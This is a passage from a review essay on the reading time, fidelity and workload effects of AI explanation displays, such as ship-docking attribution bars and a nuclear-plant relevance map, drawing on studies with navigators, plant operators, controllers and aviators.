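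The charts that were quick to read worked less well when people had to calculate with them. With the chart back in view, participants worked out how much the price would change if one feature changed. Participants who used bars made the largest errors, and those who used line graphs made the smallest. Some complained that they had to do the multiplication themselves when using the bars. Reading time is therefore a poor measure of an explanation if the reader still has to do a calculation afterward.

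### A second for each item

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) model how people reason with explanations. They assume that finding and reading one item takes 1 second and that a mental calculation takes 2 seconds. They took these values from earlier research on visual search and arithmetic.

At that rate, the four docking bars would take 4 seconds to read, or 6 with one calculation. The longest path through the docking tree, with 12 questions, would take at least 12 seconds, and all 40 attributions would take 40. An officer with 10 seconds for reading could therefore read the bars, but not the longest path or all the attributions. The rate is an assumption, and the explanations in the study had only six features, but the officer would have to read four times as fast to get through all 40 attributions in 10 seconds.

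People also take shortcuts. *CoAX* (2026) found that readers of attribution bars often looked only at the largest ones, and considered the smaller ones when the contributions nearly cancelled out. One of the students in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' interviews likewise found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. An explanation may therefore take longest to read in borderline cases, when an operator is most likely to want one. The docking display partly avoids this by leaving the signs off its four bars, so the officer can go straight to the longest bar but can't see whether its contribution is positive or negative.

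### Readers who barely look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, timed people who were free to ignore an AI's explanations. With no deadline, 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some got no explanation, and the others got feature attributions in one of three forms.

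| Form of the attributions | Time for the final choice, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Red and green highlights in the table of student data | 1.9 times |
| Separate bar chart | 3.2 times |
| Text | 4.0 times |

Spillner and colleagues point out that the highlights were in a table people had already read, whereas readers of the bar chart had to look for the features they wanted. This is some evidence for putting attributions where the operator is already looking. The comparison is imperfect because the highlights came from an earlier round of the study that used a different AI.

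The form of the explanation mattered, but so did whether the AI agreed with a person's first choice. When it did, people took about half as long. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds before the final choice, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. A low average time can therefore mean that an explanation is quick to read or that people didn't read it.

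The same kind of explanation can take very different amounts of time. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of adding text written by a language model to charts that explained an AI's output. Among 128 people, the median time on a page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, an increase that could be due to chance. In another sample of 63, the text made the median time 80% to 158% longer, depending on the scenario. A designer who had tested only the first group might have concluded that the text added almost no time. The timer also ran while people entered their ratings, so neither result measures reading time alone.

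### One word in a game

Supporters of the third view would cut the message to a one- or two-word instruction. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people take to act on one word. Seventeen people played a computer game in which they moved between three lanes to collect coins. The name of a colour appeared for 2 seconds, and players then had 9 more seconds to collect coins of that colour before the next name appeared. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond.

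Bairy and colleagues see this as support for their earlier model, which predicted that people need about 3 seconds. But the result is an average, and a warning system has to allow for slower responses too. The researchers also didn't vary how early the word appeared, so their results don't show what happens when people get less time.

People may have spent much of the 2.58 seconds on things other than reading. In a simpler task before the game, they pressed an arrow key that matched a colour name. They took 1.2 seconds on average when the answer was the up key and 3.16 seconds when it was the down key, although the words were equally short. In the game, they probably spent some of the time waiting for a coin of the right colour.

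The result is still a useful check on more ambitious designs. These players needed about 2.5 seconds to act on one familiar word, which is how long a pilot has to respond to a later collision advisory. Pilots may well be faster than the players, because they train for that response and hear the instruction spoken, but they would still not have time to read a written reason.

### Finding one reading in a control room

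Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, built a model that uses screen layout to predict how long control room operators take to find information. Students and operators followed a printed procedure in a simulated digital control room for a nuclear plant. At each step they found a parameter on the screen and checked it, while a computer recorded the time and the mouse movements. After removing outliers, the researchers had 548 successful trials.

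The model adds up four parts:

action time = visual search + mouse movement + sorting out similar labels + extra time when the screen is both crowded and confusing

or, in symbols, T = K₁N(1 + S) + [a + b log₂(D/50 + 1)] + K₂S + αSN. N is the number of visible elements, S is the share of pairs with similar names, and D is the distance the cursor travels in pixels. Xiao and colleagues fitted the other values separately for students and operators, and for easy, moderate and hard steps.

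Putting the average features of easy and hard steps into the operators' equations gives these times:

| Part | Easy step (4 elements, 489 pixels) | Hard step (13 elements, 795 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Mouse movement | 3.6 s | 10.5 s |
| Similar labels | Under 0.1 s | Under 0.1 s |
| Crowding and similarity together | Under 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 5.5 s | 11.9 s |

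The model gives plausible total times but divides them implausibly among their parts. Moving a mouse across a screen doesn't take ten seconds, and a crowded screen shouldn't be quicker to search than a sparse one. The movement term probably includes time that operators spent reading and checking. Xiao and colleagues suspect a comparable effect in steps with many similar labels. The model is therefore a weak guide to why a particular step is slow.

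On trials that Xiao and colleagues had set aside for testing, the model's predictions for each step were off by 3.17 seconds on average and had a correlation of 0.664 with the real times. The error was more than 5 seconds for 14 of 69 steps. For one step, the model predicted 17.5 seconds, but operators took 25.5. The model doesn't include time pressure, and its data leave out trials in which people failed.

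A three-second error hardly matters to a rail controller who has minutes, but it would use up nearly a third of the officer's reading time. The model is better suited to comparing two layouts than to deciding whether one fits a short time window. Its totals are still useful for spotting a possible delay with the nuclear map, on which operators press a marked system to see graphs of its readings. The map itself may need only a glance, but if checking one reading takes 5 to 12 seconds, opening several graphs could easily take half a minute.

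### When a picture is faster

The case for a mimic display depends on pictures being quicker to read than lists or separate numbers. Trials in other fields show that pictures are often quicker for some tasks.

One such task is finding the worst of many faults. In *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations*, Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) tested 43 students from power engineering classes on a diagram of an electricity grid with 118 connection points. In each of 26 trials, a failure made the voltage too low at up to 13 points. The students had to click on the point with the lowest voltage and then switch on equipment to correct the problem. One group saw the voltages as numbers on the diagram, with the low ones in large red type. A second group saw patches of colour that darkened to red as the voltage fell, and a third saw both.

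With fewer than five faults, the groups were about equally fast at finding the worst one. With five or more, the students who saw only colours took less than half as long as those who saw only numbers, and they also made fewer wrong choices in the most complex cases. The colour-only group's times didn't increase with the number of faults. Adding numbers to the colours slowed people down.

The order changed when the students had to correct the voltages, and those with numbers alone were the quickest, perhaps because a number shows exactly how far a voltage is from its limit. The colours also took about a quarter of a second longer to redraw after each action. Every group had the diagram, so this trial compares colours with numbers on the same picture. The researchers' earlier trial, on a grid with 30 points, did include a table. In that trial, people with colours picked out the worst point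 more often than people with the table or with numbers on the diagram.

Another task is taking in many values at a glance. Visual Patient is a hospital display that shows vital signs on a drawn figure of the patient instead of as the usual numbers and waveforms. The review *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* describes a test in which 32 anaesthesia doctors and nurses watched short scenes and then recalled the state of 11 vital signs. After 3 seconds, they had perceived more than twice as many with the figure as with the usual monitor. After 10 seconds, they had perceived slightly less than twice as many.

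A later study by the same research group found a shorter-lived advantage. In *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction*, 42 anaesthesia staff learned to use the figure in a half-hour class. They again perceived significantly more with it in 3 seconds, but there was no significant difference in 10 seconds. Such a picture would help most in a time window like the pilot's.

Eye-tracking results partly explain this. *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring* found that anaesthetists' eyes landed on more vital signs in the same time when they looked at the figure. They may not need to look straight at the figure. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* describes a test in which 38 anaesthetists used only their peripheral vision. The median number of changes they identified correctly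 rose from 3 with the usual monitor to 12 with the figure in one scenario, and from 3 to 8 in another. If this carried over to a picture of a ship, it would be valuable to an officer who is looking out of the window.

A graphic display doesn't help operators who miss the relevant part of it. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a trial in which 20 anaesthesiologists treated a simulated patient, half with a graphic display and half with numbers for the same variables. The graphics group was faster to detect and treat a poor blood supply to the heart, but no faster to detect a severe reaction to a transfusion. The display contained signs of the reaction, but the group hadn't noticed them. The designers later made those signs more prominent.

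Lists are better for some questions. Stanton and Stammers compared a list of timed alarm messages, a mimic diagram of the plant, and a panel of labelled tiles that light up in *Alarm Initiated Activities*. The list suited reasoning about the order of events, the mimic finding where something was, and the panel recognising a pattern. But alarms don't always appear in the order of cause and effect. If a tank leaks, its low-level alarm may come before or after the alarm for low flow through the pump, depending on the size of the tank and the alarm settings.

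These results support drawing the docking network's thruster forces on the vessel more than they support the four bars beside it. None of the trials tested pictures of attributions, and students who saw both numbers and colours took longer to find the worst fault than those who saw only colours. The bars could similarly slow the officer's reading of the ship.

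## What is lost when an explanation is shortened

The officer at the quay can probably read four bars in ten seconds, but not 40 attributions. To reduce 40 numbers to four, the docking display drops the signs, the size of the commands, the constant in each formula and the questions that led to the leaf. The nuclear map drops evidence against the diagnosis and any system that doesn't fit the expected flow of water and energy. Some of this information would just distract an operator, but some could be the only indication that the machine is wrong.

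### Opposite effects, same bar

The docking display adds up shares without their signs, so opposite effects can produce the same bar. Suppose, as an invented example, that forward speed affects only the force of the two stern thrusters.

| Share of forward speed in stern thruster 1 | In stern thruster 2 | What the speed does | Length added to the velocity bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30 | Reduces the push from both thrusters | 0.60 |
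| +0.30 | +0.30 | Increases the push from both | 0.60 |
| +0.30 | −0.30 | Increases one and reduces the other, which turns the vessel | 0.60 |

Near the quay, an officer would hope for the behavior in the first row, where the network pushes less the faster the vessel moves. In the second row it pushes harder the faster the vessel moves, but the bar is the same length in both rows. The arrows on the vessel help a little because they show whether the total force points forward, but a forward push could also be a response to the distance still to cover.

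Adding the shares with their signs wouldn't solve this, because the third row would cancel to zero and a positive share in a thruster's angle is unrelated to a positive share in its force. A designer could instead explain the total forward force, which has a clear direction. But that total depends on each force multiplied by the cosine of an angle, so the tree's linear formulas would no longer give the split directly.

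The bars also don't show the size of the commands. The total length of the bars is always 5, whether the thrusters are idling or at full power. When a thruster's force is zero, the shares for its angle still make up a fifth of that length, although the angle then has no effect on the vessel.

### Why a tall velocity bar doesn't mean high speed

A feature's share depends on its value, its weight and the size of the other terms in the formula. In the three-feature example from the start, speed had a 30% share when the vessel was 12 metres from the berth. At 2 metres, with the same speed, heading and weights, distance contributes 3 kN instead of 18, while speed still contributes −9 and heading −3. Speed's share is therefore 9/15, or 60%, twice what it was. Even if the vessel had slowed to 0.1 metres per second, speed's share would be 3/9, or 33%, still more than at 12 metres.

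A long obstacle bar can also appear when nothing is wrong. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* describes a run in which the vessel reached its berth after about 750 steps. From then on, the tree assigned the most importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, presumably the quay. An officer who had learned to treat a long obstacle bar as a warning would see a false warning every time the vessel docked safely.

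The constant missing from the display can matter more than anything shown. Suppose a leaf's formula has a constant of 40 kN and three features that contribute +3, −2 and −1 kN. The features cancel out, so the 40 kN command comes entirely from the constant. The bars would still show shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, as if the features had determined the command.

The officer might then ask why the constant is 40 kN here and perhaps 4 kN in the next leaf. The questions along the path through the tree explain the difference, but the bars omit those too. Gjærum and colleagues had reason to be careful about adding them, because even a tree that can't be simplified further may contain irrelevant questions, so the path could give the officer false reasons as well as true ones.

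### How closely the tree follows the network

All of this assumes that the tree is a good stand-in for the network. Gjærum and colleagues built three trees, two with the fixed order of questions and one without it, and tested them by giving each the same situations as the network and comparing the commands.

| Command | Average error, 100 leaves, ordered | Average error, 312 leaves, ordered | Standard deviation of the error, 312 leaves | Average error, 467 leaves, unordered |
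|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern thruster 1, force | 4.6 kN | 3.6 kN | 7.8 kN | 11.9 kN |
| Stern thruster 2, force | 4.0 kN | 3.3 kN | 7.1 kN | 9.0 kN |
| Stern thruster 1, angle | 3.4° | 2.5° | 6.9° | 7.9° |
| Stern thruster 2, angle | 4.8° | 3.7° | 8.0° | 14.1° |
| Bow thruster, force | 1.8 kN | 1.3 kN | 3.5 kN | 3.8 kN |

Cutting the tree from 312 leaves to 100 reduces accuracy by only about 1 kN or 1 degree per command, but it helps the officer little because 100 leaves are still too many to follow.

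The standard deviations are more worrying than the averages because they are at least twice as large, which suggests that most errors are small and a few are big. At full thrust, an angle error of 7 degrees directs about 12 kN of thrust sideways, nearly a quarter of what the bow thruster can produce.

Errors in individual commands can add up or cancel, so Gjærum and colleagues also compared the total force and turning effect. The tree's totals were very similar to the network's over the runs they plotted, apart from sudden jumps when the tree moved from one leaf to another.

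In another test, the trees steered. On a route close to the harbour's edge, the network docked but all three trees hit something, though the 312-leaf tree came closest to the network's path. On a harder manoeuvre that began in reverse, the two ordered trees docked according to the paper's text, but the figure caption lists them as failures. In a third case, the tree and the network both docked by different routes, and the network received a higher total reward, the score it was trained to maximise. The rewards were nearly the same when the routes were.

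The earlier tree of 681 leaves crashed about 3% more often than the network. It usually behaved much like the network, even when only one of them crashed. The two differed most when the network was failing, which is when an officer would most need a reliable explanation. The network may have had no sound strategy in those situations, or the tree may have been trained on too few examples of them.

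If the tree would output 10 kN and the network outputs 40 kN, the bars explain a command that the vessel never received. The officer cannot tell, because the shading that marks such gaps is only on the developers' display. Since both models run at the same time, a program could measure the gap continuously and grey out the bars when it gets too wide. The 2021 paper on the earlier tree suggests using the gap to alert a supervisor. Some of those alerts would be false, because a tree can also differ from the network when its route is different but also safe.

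Gjærum and colleagues would prefer to use the tree as the controller if it performed well enough, because the attributions would then describe the actual controller. For docking, however, the network still performs better. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on a vessel that follows a set path, suggests that trees could replace such networks if an expert is satisfied with their behaviour.

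### The same command for different reasons

Two models can give nearly identical commands for different reasons. Suppose a vessel slows as it approaches, so that its speed in metres per second is always 0.025 times its distance in metres. One model sets a braking force of 1 kN per metre of distance. Another sets 40 kN per metre per second of speed. At 12 metres and 0.3 metres per second, both command 12 kN, and they agree at every other point of a normal approach. But the first model's explanation would show only a distance bar, and the second's only a velocity bar.

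The difference between the two models appears when something goes wrong. If the vessel is 12 metres away and moving at 0.6 metres per second, the first model still brakes with 12 kN and the second with 24 kN. An officer would want to know which model is controlling the vessel, and a surrogate trained on normal approaches might show the wrong one.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models whose predictions agree but whose attributions differ, and links the difference to the type of model. A tree and a neural network are different types, so their attributions can differ even when their outputs match. A low output error is therefore necessary for trustworthy attribution bars, but not sufficient.

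### Evidence against the diagnosis

The nuclear map uses no surrogate, because its relevance scores come from the diagnosing network itself. It loses information through filtering, since Shin and colleagues keep only the contributions that support the diagnosis to spare operators conflicting information. Here are two invented diagnoses of a leaking steam generator tube, simplified to a single layer of the network.

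| Reading | Clear case | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator level | +3 | +3 |
| Feedwater heater temperature | +2 | +2 |
| Pressuriser level | 0 | −4 |
| Network's score for the diagnosis | 5 | 1 |
| Rescaled relevance, in the same order | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0 |

In the disputed case, the pressuriser level is strong evidence against a leak, but the network still diagnoses one by a narrow margin. The relevance scores are the same as in the clear case, and the main screen doesn't show the network's confidence, so operators can't tell a near-certain diagnosis from a doubtful one.

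The positive-only rule has other known weaknesses. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that the influence of a network's later layers shrinks as the rule passes relevance back, until in the worst case the last layer changes only the overall scale of the map. The plant's network chooses between events in its last layer, so maps for different diagnoses could look too much alike. The effect builds up more slowly in convolutional networks, and this one is shallow, so it may be mild. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which adding neurons to a network left its outputs unchanged but made the rule move nearly all the relevance to parts of the image unrelated to the result.

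Shin and colleagues' test, which replaced the most relevant readings with normal values, might not reveal such problems. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains how rules of this kind can do well in tests that block out inputs, yet produce maps that hardly change when researchers randomise the network's parameters. Randomising the plant network's parameters and checking whether the map changes would be an easy further test.

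### Evidence that doesn't fit the plant

The second filter removes systems that lie off the chosen path through the flow model. Shin and colleagues have a sensible reason for it, since an operator who can't make sense of a marker may lose time or trust. For the leaking tube, the essential service water system came first in their list of the most relevant systems, but they removed it because they judged it to be outside what operators would understand.

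The filter relies on the diagnosis it is supposed to help operators check. It considers only the paths that could follow from the event the network has named. In an invented example, the real fault is a leak in the component cooling water, but the network diagnoses a leaking steam generator tube. The relevance scores are 0.9 for the cooling water, 0.5 for the steam generator and 0.3 for the pressuriser. If the cooling water isn't on any path from a leaking tube, the filter removes its score, which was the best clue that the diagnosis was wrong. The map then marks only the steam generator and the pressuriser, which makes the wrong diagnosis look reasonable.

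Service water was also among the three most relevant systems for the loss of condenser vacuum, a quite different event, and the filter removed it there too. The network may have learned a quirk of the simulator or a real connection that the flow model lacks. Engineers would want to investigate either, but nobody who sees only the filtered map will do so. Shin and colleagues' fidelity test doesn't settle the matter, because they ran it on the scores before applying this filter.

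*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues for explanations that make sense to the user even if they leave out how the model works, and reports that users never asked to understand the algorithm's mechanics. But it treats fidelity to the underlying evidence as a separate requirement. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model may reason in ways that don't match human knowledge, and that a faithful explanation of such reasoning should look odd. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an explanation that never looks odd can deceive people about how the model works. Odd explanations are therefore the most useful to an operator deciding whether to believe a diagnosis.

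One remedy is to keep the filtered map and add a line about what is missing:

hidden share = relevance of the removed systems ÷ relevance of all systems

In the example, the hidden share is 0.9 ÷ 1.7, or 53%. A message such as "53% hidden, mainly cooling water" would take a second or two to read and give the crew a reason to look further. It would need a threshold, because the filter also hides information when the diagnosis is correct, as it did in all three of Shin and colleagues' cases. Designers could use the simulator to record the usual hidden share for each event, then show the message only when the share is unusually high.

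An experiment could test whether the message helps, and *Selective Explanations* (2023) offers a usable design. The study compared full explanations with ones filtered to match what people considered relevant. It also included extra cases in which the model was wrong, to see whether people accepted the model's errors.

### When attribution methods disagree

Even an unfiltered attribution depends on the method that produced it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

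If one method ranks four bars distance, velocity, obstacle, heading, and another ranks them obstacle, distance, velocity, heading, the correlation between the rankings is 0.4. The obstacle moves from third place to first, so a display with room for only the top one or two bars would show a different explanation for each method. That difference can be enough to change an officer's mind.

The methods disagree partly because they use different baselines. In the three-feature example, speed had a weight of −30 kN per metre per second. Compared with a vessel at rest, a speed of 0.3 m/s contributes −9 kN. Compared with a typical approach at 0.5 m/s, it contributes −30 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +6 kN. Both figures are correct, despite their opposite signs. The docking tree always uses zero as its baseline, and a distance of zero to an obstacle means a collision.

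*GRANITE* (2026) describes two other reasons why explanations differ. Methods vary in how they divide credit between features that act together, and in how they treat features that tend to change together. A docking vessel has many of both. For example, its speed matters more near the quay and usually falls as the vessel approaches. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct often means asking which assumptions one prefers.

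*XALIGN* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods can teach people something about a model. That is useful to a developer who has time to investigate, but an officer with ten seconds can't choose between two conflicting sets of bars, so the methods have to be compared before the vessel leaves port. In the thesis on path following, the tree's attributions seemed comparable to those from SHAP, which is encouraging.

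Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin could check whether the explanations were right because they had caused the faults themselves. They simulated a spacecraft approaching another, weakened one of its thrusters or reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the craft), and trained a model to detect the fault. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain the model's correct detections.

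| Approach | Method | A relevant reading ranked first | A relevant reading in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting position each time | LIME | 36% | 73% |
| Same starting position each time | SHAP | 49% | 82% |
| Varied starting positions | LIME | 27% | 60% |
| Varied starting positions | SHAP | 32% | 64% |

A display limited to the top three readings would have left out every relevant reading in 18% to 40% of cases. The explanation methods may not be the only cause. The detector performed much worse when the starting positions varied, and some of the odd rankings may accurately show that the model relied on irrelevant readings to reach correct results.

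Narayan and Martin also found that explanations got worse as they gave the detector more redundant inputs. This suggests shortening the explanation earlier, by training the model on fewer readings, so that there is less to hide afterwards. The docking network has only nine inputs, few of which could be removed. The nuclear network has 391, and its designers could test whether it diagnoses events as accurately with fewer and leaves fewer stray spots on the map.

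## Whether more information overloads trained operators

Restoring the missing signs, constants and stray systems to a display would give the operator more to read. In experiments with navigators, controllers and plant operators, extra information has mostly left workload unchanged or reduced it, although Gjærum and colleagues expected it to overload an officer who already has other displays to watch. Reading time can grow even when workload doesn't.

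### Navigators understood more but took longer

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to conditions on a ship's bridge, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and asked them to interpret the output of an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. They tested four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

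Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with such displays where time is critical.

Complex traffic reduced navigators' awareness, raised their workload and lengthened the time they took to understand the system, whatever the display showed. The exception was comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness. Navigators with more transparent displays understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. Showing that reasoning may therefore be most useful in the situations that take longest to understand.

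Longer reading and unchanged workload are compatible if people can set their own pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain display has 8 items and a navigator reads one per second. A display with reasons has 12 items and takes 12 seconds at the same pace, so the work feels no harder:

pace needed = items to read ÷ seconds available

If the ship's situation allows only 8 seconds to read 12 items, the navigator has to read 1.5 items per second, or skip four and read one per second. A display may therefore overload operators under time pressure even if it leaves their workload unchanged when they can take longer.

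The way the team developed the displays may have helped keep workload down. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information collision avoidance requires, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators. This preparation, which the docking bars lacked, should have removed some items that a navigator wouldn't use.

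More layers of information don't always help. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that added layers did not improve every level of awareness, and that participants tended towards passive decision-making. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. If a designer has room for only one addition, this preference suggests showing the plan's consequences rather than the reasons for it.

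### What 17 earlier studies found

Before the navigator experiment, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Workload rose with more transparency in two studies and fell in four, though in one of those four it fell in only two of three experiments. The other studies that reported workload found no change.

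Neither increase is a clear sign of overload. In one study, people monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers looked at the display for longer at a time, perhaps only because it showed more information. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The researchers suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

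The results also depend on what the participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | No change found | Better decisions in three studies; response times slower in one, faster in two and unchanged in one |
| Supervise the automation and step in | 5 | Lower in three, higher in one | Mostly better |
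| Only monitor the automation | 6 | Higher in one, lower in one | Little evidence |

An officer who accepts or declines an avoidance manoeuvre is doing the first task, and one who watches an automatic docking is doing the second. The evidence for both is moderately encouraging, but 12 of the 17 studies used students or other people without the relevant expertise. Only four used people who did the task in real life: nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another, and car drivers in two.

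The measures are also a reason for caution, because self-ratings may miss real effects. One study tested situation awareness by interrupting the task to ask questions about it, and also asked participants to rate their own awareness. Transparency improved their answers but not their ratings. Workload ratings may be similarly insensitive. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review of five studies, found no apparent effect on workload or response time, although in some of the studies performance got worse when people received the most information.

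### Beside the equipment or on a separate screen

The nuclear operators, all licensed, took part in three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe in their review. In the first two experiments, the more transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled. Operators also had dedicated displays for checking the automatic controllers in detail, and the system announced some of its activities aloud.

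With this information, operators found the work less complex, responded faster to plant upsets, and detected more deviations from normal operation. The second experiment also varied the spoken messages. Operators reported better situation awareness when the message stated which equipment had failed and why than when it left out the reason or when there was no message. Speech may work well for short reasons because operators can listen while watching the plant's displays.

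In the third experiment, the automation carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant. Two additional displays showed which step it had reached, what it had done and whether it had raised any alerts. Workload and situation awareness did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble monitoring the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. The automation also did much more of the work than in the first two experiments, which may have contributed to these results.

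These experiments tested displays of what automation was doing. None tested a neural network's diagnosis of a fault, though the spoken reason for an equipment failure comes closest. Shin and colleagues had not tested their map with operators, and Cho and Lee had not yet measured the effects of their screen. Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment suggests that trials of the map or the screen should count the plant problems that operators miss while reading it, since a workload questionnaire might not reveal them.

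### What brain activity showed and controllers said

Workload can be measured from brain activity as well as from ratings. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recorded the brain activity of 11 experts and 10 students in a simulator in Toulouse. The experts had worked as controllers for 15 years on average, and most were now instructors. The students were about to finish their training.

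A program proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. The plain display showed the proposed routes, the orders the controller should give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heatmap, with green areas where an aircraft could change course safely and red areas where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another.

Unlike the heatmap behind the nuclear map, which shows the inputs that influenced the program, this one shows the alternatives that the program explored. A controller can use this heatmap to check whether an aircraft could have turned left instead of right, so it resembles a contrastive explanation more than a feature attribution.

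Cartocci and colleagues estimated workload from two brain rhythms, called theta and alpha:

workload index = theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity towards the back

Theta activity tends to rise with mental effort and alpha activity tends to fall, so both changes raise the index. For example, if theta fell from 6 to 5.4 units while alpha stayed at 4, the index would fall from 1.5 to 1.35.

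The index was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and the effect was about the same for experts and students. The effect was small, with the choice of display accounting for only 1.6% of the variation in the index. About nine tenths of the variation came from individual differences unrelated to the display or expertise.

In questionnaires, both groups said they were more willing to use the system with the heatmap. In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain display and warned that the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

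Brain activity alone can't show which display is better. The heatmap may have made the proposal easier to check, or the controllers may have checked it less thoroughly, and either would reduce their effort. Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately the controllers resolved the conflicts, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

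Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, put their participants under more time pressure. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once in ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They answered warning lights within five seconds, retuned a radio when instructed, kept a drifting circle on a target, and managed the fuel in two tanks.

An automated system could take over some of these tasks when it estimated that the aviator's workload was too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act. In the other half, aviators saw only the switches for the automation.

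Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend leaving it off by default. Their averages don't clearly support this. The table combines sessions in which the aviators decided when to hand over a task with those in which the system decided. The researchers reversed some scores for their analysis, and the table reverses them back, so higher performance scores are better.

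| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rated during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for answering the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction of what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

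The aviators' workload ratings hardly differed. With the panel, they appear to have coordinated the tasks and predicted events better, although they understood the current situation less well. The conclusion about workload comes from a statistical test that combined ten measures. Such a test can show that two displays had different effects, but researchers still have to determine which one made people work harder. Unless the signs in the published averages are wrong, the researchers seem to have misread the direction of the largest difference.

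Because of this inconsistency, the experiment is weak evidence for overload. It gives clearer evidence that aviators understood the situation better when they decided whether to hand over a task. They scored about 0.84 for understanding in that case and 0.64 when the system decided for them, a larger difference than the panel made.

### What seafarers thought of two importance scores

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that showed people something much closer to the docking bars, with importance scores for a ship's speed and rudder alongside a recommended action. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and the researchers had also invited nautical students.

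Respondents looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the scores and the recommendation. The researchers had written these explanations to match the correct decision, without using a working system to produce them.

Most respondents found the output easy to understand, and their trust in the assistant was about the same in both encounters. Some thought it would save time or help an officer understand the traffic. Others worried about information overload, distraction and more alarms on the bridge.

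These are all opinions. Jirak and colleagues didn't measure workload or test whether the scores helped anybody decide faster or better. Respondents generally said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, but they had little reason to change it, since most had already interpreted the situation correctly and the assistant was always right. It is also much easier to find two scores clear on a still image than to use them while a ship approaches the quay.

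### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Extra information | Time pressure | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 2024 | 34 navigators | The system's reasoning and inputs | Reading time varied with the display | None |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiments 1 and 2 | Licensed nuclear operators | The automation's activity, partly shown beside the equipment | Upsets in the plant | Lower |
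| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiment 3 | Licensed nuclear operators | The automation's activity, on separate displays | Upsets in the plant | None |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 expert and 10 student controllers | Safe and unsafe changes of course | No deadline reported | Slightly lower |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Estimated workload and the automation's thresholds | Five seconds for some responses | None in ratings; other measures unclear |
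| Jirak and colleagues | 66 seafarers and nautical students | Importance scores for speed and rudder | No deadline reported | Not measured |

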